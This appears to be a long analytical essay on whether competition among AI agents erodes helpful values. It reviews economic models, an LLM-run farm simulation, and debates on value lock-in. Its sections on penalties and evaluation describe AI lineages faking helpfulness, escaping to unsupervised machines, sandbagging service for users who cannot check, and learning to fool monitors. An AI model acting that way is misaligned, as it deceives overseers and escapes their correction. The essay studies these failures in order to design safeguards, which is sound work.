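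Wei Dai objects more broadly that humans make mistakes. An AI that defers to its user will go along with the user's errors, so it may fail to copy a strategy that the user can't understand. Christiano answers that users could give broad instructions, such as to make money and keep them in control of it. That would help with complicated investments, but users would still have to decide how much to save and whom to trust. Christiano himself worries that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

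### Whether competition can produce good values

The arguments so far treat good values as something competition might remove, but Beren, as described earlier, thinks competition produced them. In his December 2025 talk, he traces several drives to it. Affection gives animals friends who help them when they are in trouble. Play and curiosity lead them to explore. Anger makes them punish cheats, and he thinks even envy is useful because it works against large gaps in power. Humans built on these drives with ideas they could teach, such as honour and justice, and later with liberalism, which lets people who disagree work together. Cooperation has evolved independently many times, so he thinks AI populations might develop something similar.

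Beren also rejects the idea that values depend on slack, a surplus that lets creatures do things competition wouldn't reward. Most changes to a well-adapted creature make it worse, so he expects slack to produce aimless drift. He may be right about slack, but that doesn't make competition a reliable source of goodness. Both might usually produce things that nobody would value.

Beren also expects cooperative values to evolve only where agents can communicate well and both sides gain from dealing with each other. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have less to trade than two humans, who each want many things. AI systems might also cooperate without human-like values. If they could read one another's minds, cheating might become impossible and rules against it unnecessary. If they could merge, they might not need to trade.

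The condition that agents have roughly equal power is the hardest for humans to meet. Beren distinguishes being more powerful than any other agent from being more powerful than all the others combined. Suppose one AI system has 30% of all power, ten others have about 7% each, and humans have the remaining 0.1%. The strongest system has to restrain itself because any five of the others can outmatch it. But humans have too little power to affect whether a coalition is strong enough, so no coalition has to offer them anything.

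Cooperation among AI systems could therefore flourish without including humans, as Beren accepts. Humans cooperate on a vast scale and still treat many animals terribly. Companies keep promises and protect their reputations, but a world of only companies would have nobody to benefit. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits will stop when the benefit ends, whereas a friend might not. Competition could preserve the behaviour people associate with good values while removing the concern for others that makes it valuable.

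Beren tentatively suggests two approaches. Developers could align as many AI systems as possible, so that the majority has good reason to unite against a dangerous few. Humans could also join the AI economy more directly through devices that connect brains to computers. Under the first approach, developers could choose different values as long as these overlap enough to include human welfare, but the majority would have to notice the dangerous systems and act in time.

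Some formal work also suggests that competition doesn't always destroy welfare. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk in which Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, used evolutionary game theory to argue that competing states can reach an equilibrium that preserves their citizens' welfare. Having only two competing states is one of the conditions that favour this outcome, so the result may not apply to a world with thousands of rival AI systems.

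### A checklist for any value

A strategist can test a value by asking how much it slows growth, whether that slowdown can be postponed, whether rivals can exploit the value, and whether partners reward it. The table gives provisional answers for five values.

| Value | Cost in growth | Can the cost wait? | Can rivals exploit it? | Do partners reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating happy lives in the far future | Whatever is spent on them | Almost entirely | Only if they can seize the savings | Rarely |
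| Keeping present-day humans alive and well | Roughly fixed, so small in a rich economy | No | Yes, by threatening the humans | Mainly where humans hold power or property |
| Honesty | The profits from deception | No | Yes, by lying to agents that won't lie back | Yes, if they expect to deal again |
| Refusing to threaten or harm | Lost bargaining power | No | Yes, by making threats of their own | Sometimes, because allies feel safer |
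| Checking what successors will value | Time and testing | No, because mistakes get passed on | Yes, by expanding faster | Only if they can verify the checks |

The last column depends on who the partners are. When someone at Carlsmith's talk suggested that markets reward goodness, Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has money. Two unconscious agents, one wanting staples and the other paperclips, could trade profitably without benefiting anyone.

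The answers can partly offset one another. Suppose that dishonest agents grow at 10% a year, and that giving up deception would lower an agent's growth by 2 percentage points. If partners offer honest agents better terms that add 1.5 points, honest agents grow at 9.5%, and their share falls from 50% to about 39% after a century. If the better terms add 2.5 points, their share rises instead.

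## Designing rules and incentives under which helpful agents persist

The honest agents in the last example spread or declined depending on the terms their partners offered. Carlsmith worried that agents who give up a little goodness for power will win. One answer is to design rules and incentives so that helping humans also brings an agent more trade, money or copies. A few economists have used equations and small simulations to work out when this could succeed. Their results describe invented populations and are not evidence about how deployed agents behave.

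### Self-promoting machines in a market

The earliest of these results is discouraging. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. The software on each machine determines how much of its output goes into new machines, which inherit that software. An efficient machine makes just enough new machines to replace itself and devotes the rest of its output to consumer goods. A small copying error might produce a machine that makes slightly more new machines, and this type will spread unless something stops it.

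If buyers can read the software exactly, self-promoting machines sell for less, firms use them less, and the type disappears. But Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers see only a noisy measure of what each machine produces, even an almost perfect one, the only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines and humans consume nothing.

The proof depends on very small deviations. As a deviation shrinks, its reproductive advantage shrinks in proportion, but the penalty from market prices shrinks much faster. Suppose a machine that makes a fraction *d* too many machines gains an advantage of *d* and suffers a penalty of 50*d*². If *d* is 10%, the 50% penalty exceeds the 10% advantage and the type dies out, but if *d* is 1%, the penalty is only 0.5%, which is less than the 1% advantage, and the type spreads.

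It would spread slowly, though. With a net advantage of 0.5% per generation, a type that began as one machine in a million would need about 2,800 generations to reach half of the total. People might improve their measurements in that time. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a comment on an earlier draft, suggests another possible solution. The economy in the model can double its output by doubling its inputs. If costs rose with scale instead, it would be harder for machines that only reproduced to persist.

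### Agents that police one another

Humans remain in charge in that economy, as owners and customers. Chassang instead assumes that humans have lost all control over which agents multiply, and asks whether the agents could keep one another helpful. His agents run farms that grow either barley or hops. In each round, a barley farm meets a random hops farm, and each can read the other's principles before deciding whether to trade. If both agree, they make beer, and each farm sends a share *s* of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die every round, and the survivors win the vacant plots in proportion to what they invested.

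In the mathematical version, a farm chooses *s* to maximise log(1 − *s*) + *a* log(*s*), where *a* measures how much it cares about humans. The best choice is

*s* = *a*/(1 + *a*)

A selfish farm (*a* = 0) keeps all its beer. A farm with *a* = 1 sends half its beer to humans and has only half left to invest, so it expands half as fast as a selfish farm that makes the same amount. If 40 of 100 farms died each round, and only one farm was selfish at the start while the other 99 had *a* = 1, selfish farms would become the majority after about 15 rounds, ignoring chance.

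The altruists could refuse to trade with selfish farms. That helps, but nobody enforces the refusal. A farm that shares its beer and trades with everyone loses no partners, and it gains extra trades whenever selfish farms appear. As such lax farms become common, selfish farms find partners again. Adding a rule against trading with lax farms leads to the same problem, because nobody enforces that rule either.

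Chassang shows that a recursive rule solves this problem. Each farm refuses any partner that doesn't follow the whole set of rules, including this one. If a rare farm drops any part of the rules, it then has almost nobody to trade with. In a very large population with an occasional deviant, the rule-followers always recover.

### Why recursive enforcement holds and then collapses

The refusal to trade also hurts the farms that enforce it. Let *u* be the share of selfish farms. Selfish farms can trade only with each other, so they invest *u* on average. Enforcers also trade only with each other and give away *s*, so they invest (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*). The two are equal when

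*u* = (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*)

which is one third if enforcers give away half. Below that point the selfish farms shrink, which is why the arrangement lasts longer than simple altruism. Above it, the enforcers have too few partners left. When 60% of farms are selfish, they expand three times as fast as the enforcers, and at 80% they expand eight times as fast. Altruists who traded with everyone would be at only a twofold disadvantage, so recursive enforcement collapses faster once it starts to fail.

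The reverse shift is harder because enforcers start to gain only once they make up two thirds of the population. If mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions, a population of *N* farms therefore spends only about (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1) of its time under enforcement. With ten farms that give away half, this is about 0.2%.

However, the formula describes the very long run. Chassang's equations also imply that a single selfish farm among 99 enforcers would have only about a four in a billion billion chance of taking over. If mutants arrived one at a time, the norm could last almost indefinitely. It is much more fragile if many farms change at once, for instance because they all install the same update.

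Chassang's remedy is "pragmatic" enforcement. Pragmatic farms behave selfishly while they are few. They start refusing outsiders only when they are at least half of the population. They start sharing at a higher threshold, which must be at least 1/(2 − *s*) of the population, where *s* is the share they eventually give away. If they give away half, for example, the threshold must be at least two thirds. With these thresholds, pragmatic farms never expand more slowly than selfish ones. As mutations become very rare, the population spends at least half its time in a state where every farm is pragmatic and shares with humans.

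The drawback of this resilience is that humans get nothing while the pragmatic farms are below the sharing threshold. When these farms are in a minority, they differ from selfish ones only in their written principles. They therefore have no advantage over selfish farms, and only chance can bring them back to a majority.

### What happened in the simulation

Chassang tested these ideas with farms run by a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Each run of the game started with 100 farms with the same written principles and lasted 100 rounds, and he did ten runs for each starting set of principles. Forty farms died each round, and each new farm inherited its parent's principles. Each round, the model also had a 25% chance of rewriting one of a farm's principles from scratch, and it then revised the whole list.

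All the farms began with a commitment to send at least half of their beer to humans.

| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners without these trading rules | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
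| Pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

(Beer is the total over 100 rounds, averaged over ten runs.)

Humans received a larger share of the beer under recursive enforcement than under ordinary enforcement, but recursive enforcement prevented so many trades that the amount they received was about the same. Pragmatic enforcement gave them roughly a quarter more than either. With ten runs each, that difference is borderline statistically significant. Pragmatic farms also came first when Chassang used two weaker models, although one of these tests had only a single run for each set of principles. In another single run, ordinary enforcement beat recursive enforcement.

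None of the principles lasted. By the final 20 rounds, farms in the first three groups were sending only about 6% of their beer to humans, and sharing declined among the pragmatic farms too. The farms rarely became openly selfish. A farm's list of principles was also its only memory, with room for ten entries of up to 50 words, so advice about which seeds grew best competed for space with commitments to humans. Late in the game, farms were still refusing trades, a habit meant to protect sharing, even though they were giving humans very little themselves.

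The pragmatic farms in the simulation also differed from those in the theory. They were instructed to give 30% even to humans in a selfish neighbourhood, instead of nothing, and to relax their trading rules when average sharing in the previous round fell below 40%. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of flexible enforcement more than the proof's particular thresholds. The high rates of death and mutation, which Chassang chose to save computing costs, also make it hard to say how long any of these norms would last at lower rates.

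### Helping humans as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers AI systems that sometimes need human help. Copies of the same model share weights, data centres and suppliers, so one flaw, power shortage or shutdown order can stop all of them at once. Somebody then has to repair and restart them. Helping people slows a lineage's growth in ordinary times, but if people prefer to restart the copies that helped them, the lineage recovers better after a failure.

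Suppose that copies that help leave 10% fewer offspring than copies that don't, and that one failure occurs in 50 generations, after which humans restart only the helpful copies. A lineage that never helps dies out in the failure. A lineage in which every copy helps survives whole, but grows 10% less in each of the other 49 generations. If only a fifth of the copies help, the lineage loses 2% in each ordinary generation, and a fifth of it survives the failure. After 50 generations, this lineage is about 13 times as large as the one that always helped.

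Selection can therefore favour some helpfulness even though no AI system intends to be kind or plans for the failure. For this to happen, humans must favour the helpful copies in particular, and AI's dependence on humans is not enough. If aligned systems make people healthier and richer, and people then restart every system, selfish lineages benefit without contributing.

Lo and Zhao calculate the share of helpful behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest. Let

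- *p* be the chance of a shared failure in each generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment;
- *c* be the fraction of its offspring that a copy gives up by helping;
- *s* be the accuracy of human help, so that people restart a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*;
- *k* be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what humans can do for it.

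If humans only repair AI systems and give no other rewards, the best share is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *k*)/(2*s* − 1)

with results below 0 counting as 0 and results above 1 as 1. The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance. The rest is what the lineage can get without paying for it, either because humans restart selfish copies by mistake or because the lineage restarts them itself.

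For any helpfulness to survive, *s* has to be above

[(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *k*) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

and *k* has to be below

(2*s* − 1)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*)

In one of Lo and Zhao's cases, *p* is 2% and *c* is 10%. Even if humans make no mistakes, helpfulness disappears once a lineage's ability to restore itself reaches about 20% of humans' ability to restore it. If the lineage can't restore itself at all, humans still need an accuracy above 85.5% for helpfulness to persist. The table applies the formula to this case.

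| Accuracy of human help | No self-repair | Self-repair at 10% of human capacity | Self-repair at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The entries are the shares of helpful behaviour that selection favours.)

Even in the best cell, AI systems act selfishly four fifths of the time. Rewards in ordinary times can achieve much more than rescue after failures. Suppose people also give the systems they favour extra computing power or money, worth a fraction *B* of a copy's normal offspring. Selection then favours complete helpfulness if

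(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*

Helping may put a system at a disadvantage of, say, 10%. If we can tell helpful systems from selfish ones with 95% accuracy, a reward of about 11% is enough for the helpful ones to persist, however rare failures are. But at 50% accuracy, no reward works, because selfish systems receive it just as often.

The insurance argument assumes that copies in a lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage whose copies all do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none, and less self-repair is enough to end helpfulness. Copies with the same weights and similar instructions may well behave alike, so the mixed outcome in the table could be hard to reach.

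### Whether the surviving help is enough for humans

An AI population can keep some helpful habits and still drive humans into decline. Let *b* be the benefit of helpful activity to human population growth and *d* the harm from selfish activity. Let *g* be the growth rate of the human population without AI, and *L* the greatest weight that AI activity can have as AI systems come to outnumber people. Lo and Zhao find that humans survive alongside a fast-growing, self-sufficient AI population only if the helpful share is above

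(*d* − *g*/*L*)/(*b* + *d*)

If the influence of AI has no upper limit, the share of AI activity that must be helpful to keep humans from declining is *d*/(*b* + *d*), where *b* is the good done by a unit of helpful activity and *d* is the harm done by a unit of selfish activity. When *b* and *d* are equal, half of AI activity has to be helpful. In the numerical case above, selection never favours a helpful share above 20%, so humans would decline unless *b* were more than four times *d*.

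The requirements for accuracy and dependence also become stricter if humans need a helpful share of at least 10%. Human accuracy then has to exceed 91.5% instead of 85.5%, and self-repair has to stay below about 10% of human capacity instead of 20%. Between the looser and stricter limits, an observer could find helpful AI systems everywhere and wrongly conclude that humans were safe.

When AI systems depend completely on humans for repair, humans have some protection even if the systems' helpfulness is too low. A shrinking human population can repair fewer AI systems, so failures reduce the AI population more and its harmful influence falls. In Lo and Zhao's simulation, humans then recover and the cycle begins again. This prevents extinction in the model, but a future of repeated collapses would hardly be a success.

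When AI systems can restore themselves, luck may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures. In 52% of them, helpfulness reached the required level within ten human generations, and the human population kept growing after that. Frequent early failures helped because they slowed the growth of the AI population while humans built up their capacity to make repairs.

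Nobody has measured the quantities in these formulas, so Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations, assuming no self-repair and no rewards in ordinary times. Selection favoured enough helpfulness in only 2.4% of them. Ordinary rewards worth 20% of a copy's normal offspring raised this to 36.4%. More generous assumptions about failures, costs, accuracy and human needs raised it to 99.7% without any rewards. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose and are not probabilities of survival, but they suggest that rescue alone is a weak incentive unless several conditions are favourable at once.

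Human survival here also means that the population doesn't fall to zero. People could meet that standard while losing their freedom or most of what they value, so a strategist should treat it as a minimum.

### How harsh penalties can backfire

While people still control which systems run, they can punish selfish ones directly by reducing how often they are copied. An AI lineage might respond by helping, but it might also fake helpfulness or escape to machines that nobody supervises. Lo and Zhao let *e* be the chance that an evaluator misjudges a system and *F* the cost of the cheaper way to cheat. Real helpfulness wins only if the penalty, as a fraction of offspring, is above

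*c*/(1 − 2*e* + *ce*)

and below

(*F* − *c*)/[*e*(1 − *c*)]

In one example, helping reduces a system's payoff by 10%, faking by 15%, and escaping by 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. The penalty must then be between about 12% and 56%. If it is lower, selfish systems do better by accepting it. If it is higher, it harms misjudged helpful systems so much that faking becomes the better strategy.

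Better evaluation can remove the upper limit on the penalty. If evaluators were wrong only 5% of the time, even a total ban on copying the systems they judged selfish would favour real helpfulness. But if faking took no more effort than helping, no penalty would work, so making deception harder matters as much as detecting it.

A separate simulation supports the same conclusion. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), most strategies for aligning a population ended with deceptive models that scored well on tests but had little real value. No single measure prevented this without greatly reducing performance, but improving the evaluators while also adapting the tests did.

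Milder penalties are also easier to correct after a mistake. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes adapting Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources to firms that employ AI agents, and uses graduated sanctions as a worked example. Under graduated sanctions, if an evaluator wrongly accused a helpful agent, the agent would lose little at first and so have less reason to start faking.

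Penalties also stop working when control ends. Suppose that being completely helpful reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% per AI generation, that 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, and that humans no longer favour helpful systems. A completely helpful lineage would then shrink, relative to a selfish one, to about 8% of its former size in one human generation. Rewards that outlast the controls therefore have to be in place before the controls are lifted.

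### What each design takes for granted

Chassang's work suggests that companies and agents should make trade depend on how partners treat humans, and should start while selfish agents are still rare. Trading on these terms requires partners to know one another's rules. A developer can publish its principles, as Anthropic does for its Claude models, but outsiders can't easily check that those principles govern every decision. A full check might also expose trade secrets. Chassang suggests judging agents by their choices in context instead, but those judgements will sometimes be wrong.

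Errors would weaken recursive enforcement. If each enforcer misread one partner in ten, selfish or not, only 81% of trades between enforcers would go through, and enforcers would sometimes trade with selfish farms. The share of selfish farms needed to start a collapse would fall from 33% to about 24%.

Trade sanctions also work only if agents need one another. If a single company grew both the barley and the hops, nobody could punish it by refusing to trade. Chassang accepts that his approach fails where production is heavily concentrated. He adds that many independent agents could police one another even if most ran on models from a few providers, though those agents might share the providers' flaws.

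Lo and Zhao's work implies that people should improve evaluation before raising penalties, and direct rewards at helpful lineages. How much evaluation error people can tolerate depends on what agents can do. In the numerical case, some helpfulness survives 10% errors because a copy either provides a service or doesn't. Ely and Szentes reach a far bleaker result because their machines can become selfish in steps too small for buyers to notice. A real AI system could probably do the same, for example by giving slightly worse service to people who can't check it. Evaluators should therefore look for slow trends across a lineage as well as single violations.

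Evaluation also costs money, and everybody benefits from it whether they pay or not. Lo and Zhao show that humans who check AI systems can lose out to those who leave the checking to others, and helpfulness then collapses. They model this as selection among human types, which would take many generations. The same problem could arise much sooner among companies, since those that pay for careful evaluation have an expense their rivals avoid. A levy on all AI companies could fund evaluation.

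Chassang also recommends holding some capability in reserve, as doctors do with certain antibiotics. If monitoring systems are more capable than the agents they monitor and have had little contact with them, the agents have had less chance to learn to fool the monitors. To do this, companies would have to delay releasing their best models.

**Dependence on humans.** Rewards and rescue influence AI lineages only while humans control something those lineages need. People could keep control of repairs, hardware or electricity, and limits on copying would help by making it harder for agents to restart themselves. But customers want services that recover quickly from failures, which gives developers a commercial reason to build systems that repair themselves. Lo and Zhao find that the shift from helpfulness to self-repair could be abrupt, because once spending on self-repair protects a lineage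 better than spending on helpfulness does, selection favours moving the whole budget to self-repair.

Growth in the AI population can end its dependence on human help without any new technology. Suppose a lineage's capacity for self-repair is 2% of what humans offer each copy. If the population grows tenfold and human capacity stays the same, each copy gets a tenth as much human help, and self-repair rises to 20% of that help, the limit in the earlier case. This applies to help that people have to ration, such as spare hardware or engineers' time, but not to software patches, which can repair any number of copies at once.

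Developers could estimate the ratio directly by shutting down a group of agents in a sealed network and measuring how much of the group recovers with and without human help. A single test wouldn't reveal much about the distant future, but a rising ratio over successive models would be a warning that human rewards were losing influence.

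## Choosing between fixing values early and keeping many values in play

Rewards from humans lose their influence on AI systems once those systems can manage without human help. People who expect this to happen could try to settle what the systems care about while humans still build them. MacAskill would rather postpone such decisions and keep power divided among people who disagree. Hanson would let values keep changing, as they always have. The choice depends largely on whether losing good values seems worse than making bad ones permanent.

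### What people could fix early

The best argument for fixing values early is Assadi's point that competition changes the agents who might later want to stop it. If honesty disappears from a population of agents because it puts them at too great a disadvantage, there may be nobody left who wants to restore it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that human values may be fragile, meaning that losing even one could ruin the future. For example, beings who had lost only their capacity for boredom might spend eternity repeating one excellent experience. Carlsmith examines this claim in an essay on who should control the future. If the claim is true, people should protect all their values before competition removes any. But a small mistake in writing those values down could then ruin the future too, which is a reason not to rush.

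People who fix specific aims, such as creating as much happiness as possible, risk preserving the moral errors of their own time. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and that people now slaughter over 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. A charter written in 1900 would not have mentioned it. Many victims of past wrongs won better treatment by protesting and striking, but farmed animals can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

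Agreement about values today is weak evidence that anyone has the right ones. Nearly everyone values health, partly because it helps with almost any other goal. If people had much more power to redesign lives, those who care only about pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which would look worse and worse to those who care about satisfying preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart.

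Another option is to fix a procedure for working out what matters. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that this is an easier target, because a slightly wrong way of reasoning about ethics may correct itself, whereas an agent with slightly wrong values will probably try to keep them. But the procedure's designers must decide, for instance, how much weight to give intuitions and how far the conclusions may stray from them. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect different procedures to reach the same answer if there are no objective moral facts. People might also ignore the answer. MacAskill also doubts that companies will build AI systems with this kind of moral uncertainty, because they want models to make predictable, uncontroversial judgements.

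Fixing only a few prohibitions, such as bans on conquest and torture, leaves the most room for disagreement but protects the least, since the spenders in the earlier example could lose almost their entire share without anyone breaking a rule. Adding more permanent rules makes it more likely that at least one will turn out to be bad. If each rule independently has a 95% chance of still being good centuries from now, the chance that all of them are still good is 86% with three rules but only 36% with twenty.

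### Keeping options open

MacAskill thinks people should act as though they have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. His essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* compares this to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will help. The features he suggests include a low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and decisions in which better arguments win over time.

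A commenter on the essay asked when this advice would differ from solving urgent problems one at a time. It probably would for distant space. Nobody urgently needs a rule about other stars, but a bad rule could be very hard to reverse. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Other restrictions could take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

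He also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat's founders began with interim agreements, which helped bring in other countries because they were temporary. Negotiations on permanent terms started five years later and took another four, so anyone who writes an expiry date should decide what happens if the talks overrun.

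MacAskill argues for sharing power because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. However, he also gives an argument for concentrating it. Suppose a great future requires good answers to five separate questions. If a different person decides each question, with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 8%. A single decision-maker who is equally likely to get everything right or everything wrong has a 50% chance. This comparison assumes that good judgement on one question nearly guarantees it on the others, which seems doubtful. MacAskill also warns that people who want to put a wise person in charge may misjudge who is wise, especially if they choose themselves.

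### The long reflection

The most ambitious way to keep options open is the "long reflection". *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a definition from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, in which civilisation would spend perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. Other proposed lengths range from centuries to millions of years.

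Hanson opposed the long reflection in a 2021 post, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, and the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his reasons. He argues that many small choices about work, families and technology push in the same direction, and within decades add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world, which might never end if a small group could veto ending it.

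One reply in the discussion is that people could forbid only changes that can never be reversed and allow those that are just hard to reverse. Hanson answers that almost anything except extinction could be reversed with unlimited resources. That is a fair objection to a general ban, but a delay on claiming other stars would affect few everyday choices. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a different worry, that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

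Selection would also continue during the reflection unless somebody stopped it. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one grows by 0.01% a year while the other stays the same size. After 10,000 years, the static group's share of resources has fallen from 50% to 27%. A society that wanted to hear both sides at the end would have to control even very small differences in growth.

### Accepting that descendants will differ

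In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that much of what people fear from AI would happen without it. Our descendants will probably become much more powerful than us and hold values we don't share, and if change is fast enough, we will live to come into conflict with them. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he describes human-level AI systems as our descendants rather than as competing aliens, and argues that it would be an evolutionary mistake to fight them for seeming strange.

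*Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, another of Carlsmith's essays, identifies the main dispute as whether AI systems are more likely than future humans to kill everyone, and more likely to create a future with almost no value. People who worry about AI believe both claims, and Hanson denies both. Even if AI systems count as our descendants, we can accept that their values will differ from ours and still object to being killed by them. Whether Hanson is right depends on how particular systems behave.

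Hanson's position also depends on what he values. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of copied human minds, and one participant in the forum discussion said that such a future contained very little of what we value. Hanson replied that it contains a great deal that he values, probably more than today's world does. He prefers an unconstrained version of that future to an eternal long reflection, and he isn't confident that rules made after a shorter reflection would improve it.

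In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson also objects to the term "lock-in" as MacAskill used it in *What We Owe the Future*, saying that it mixes up two processes. In the first, a power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any deviation. In the second, competition among many changing agents might make the fittest values the most common without anyone taking over, if conditions stay stable.

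Hanson doubts that a takeover would follow just because software need not die. Firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values change. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. These are good counterexamples to the claim that immortality alone is enough, but Finnveden and colleagues also propose error-corrected copies and checks against the original, which no firm has.

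The two processes call for conflicting remedies. Dividing power makes a takeover harder, but restraining competition requires someone strong enough to restrain everyone. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger of those institutions.

### How diversity feeds selection

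Keeping many values in play protects against the possibility that any one of them is wrong, but it also gives selection more variation to act on. Suppose ten groups with different values start with equal resources and grow at rates from 9.1% to 10% a year, in equal steps. After 500 years, the fastest-growing group has 37% of total resources and the slowest has 0.6%. A population with one set of values would avoid this competition, but it would have no alternative if those values were wrong.

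The statistician R. A. Fisher found that, in the simplest models, selection raises a population's average growth rate each year by roughly the variance in growth rates among its members. Groups could therefore disagree forever about religion, art and the meaning of life without selection acting on those differences, as long as their beliefs didn't affect how fast they grew. So the aim is to weaken the link between a group's values and its growth, which doesn't require everyone to agree.

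A commenter on MacAskill's viatopia essay suggests using selection instead, by encouraging many kinds of civilisation and rewarding those whose members live well. That could work if someone could measure welfare accurately, but based on Ely and Szentes' model, even small measurement errors could favour agents that only appear to promote welfare.

Protecting each group's share of resources is a more modest option. Suppose the spenders own 10% of all resources and grow at 9% a year while the reinvestors grow at 10%. A levy of 1% of the reinvestors' yearly gain, paid to the spenders, would hold the spenders at 10% indefinitely. If the spenders started with 50%, holding them there would take a levy of 5%. The levy would end the competition for shares between the groups, but not within them. A spender who quietly reinvested would gain on the other spenders, and eventually most of the protected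 share might belong to people who no longer cared about what it was meant to protect.

### Trading between value systems

Trade can help groups keep what matters most to each of them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to leave nature alone, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. In a winner-takes-all contest, each side gets a value of 50 on average. If the welfarists instead use only the methods that disturb nature least, each side gets 60 for certain.

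Moorhouse and MacAskill expect even larger gains in the far future. People with ordinary tastes might be satisfied with the Milky Way, leaving the other galaxies to utilitarians who want as many happy lives as possible. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a similar disagreement between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and those who hope for "worthy successors" very unlike us. These two groups might also divide space. Some groups could instead share the same resources. If one values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could create beings who have both.

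Such deals are much harder when both sides always want more of everything. Two groups that each want every galaxy devoted to worshipping its own god have almost nothing to exchange, although their values look similar. Either would find it easier to deal with environmentalists. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that timing matters, because people today may accept a modest amount of goods they soon get enough of, but once they are very rich, they may want ever more of something else, such as galaxies to collect.

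Threats could undo all of this. For example, a group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a group that does care hands over resources. Suppose carrying out threats uses a tenth of all resources, and each unit used this way does five times as much harm as a normal unit does good. The future is then worth 0.9 − 0.5, or 40% of its potential. If threats use a sixth of all resources, it's worth nothing. Shared rules against aggression therefore need to cover extortion as well as theft and conquest. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

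Majority rule has a different weakness, since a majority could ban something it cares little about even if a minority cares about it deeply. A charter could prevent this by giving each group a protected area where it can act without anyone's approval, within limits on cruelty.

### Seeking too much control

Carlsmith worries that if tiny differences in values ruin the future, as the argument from fragile values claims, then other humans are dangerous too. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness would each regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. By the same logic, people could trust only their present selves to rule, because their future selves might read a book or fall in love and change their minds.

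He doesn't accept that conclusion and questions many of its premises. He points out that people have never relied on sharing exactly the same goals. They can live together partly because checks and balances prevent anyone from gaining absolute power, so they don't need to know how their neighbours would use it. He would therefore treat AI alignment partly as a problem of balancing power. But a balance among agents that want only staples or thumbtacks would have little value, so agents with good values still need enough power to protect themselves.

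The *1-page outline of Carlsmith's otherness and control series* quotes him as saying that he feels uncomfortable about trying to control the values of future humans, and that he thinks AI alignment work should prompt the same discomfort. Parents face a mild version of this problem. They can teach a child not to hurt people without trying to decide what the child will believe at forty. Developers can't be quite so hands-off, because they have to give an AI system some initial values, but they can still choose how hard it will be for later generations to change those values.

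### A worked case

Suppose several governments and AI developers draft a charter for AI agents before any population of agents can support itself. They have to decide how long each clause should last and what would show that they had chosen badly.

| Clause | How long it lasts | A sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No conquest, theft or extortion | Permanent | Enforcers treat peaceful dissent as aggression |
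| Anyone may criticise the charter and propose changes | Permanent | Nobody has proposed a change for decades |
| Groups with slower-growing values keep a minimum share of resources | Permanent, with a revisable percentage | Members of the protected groups come to behave like their rivals |
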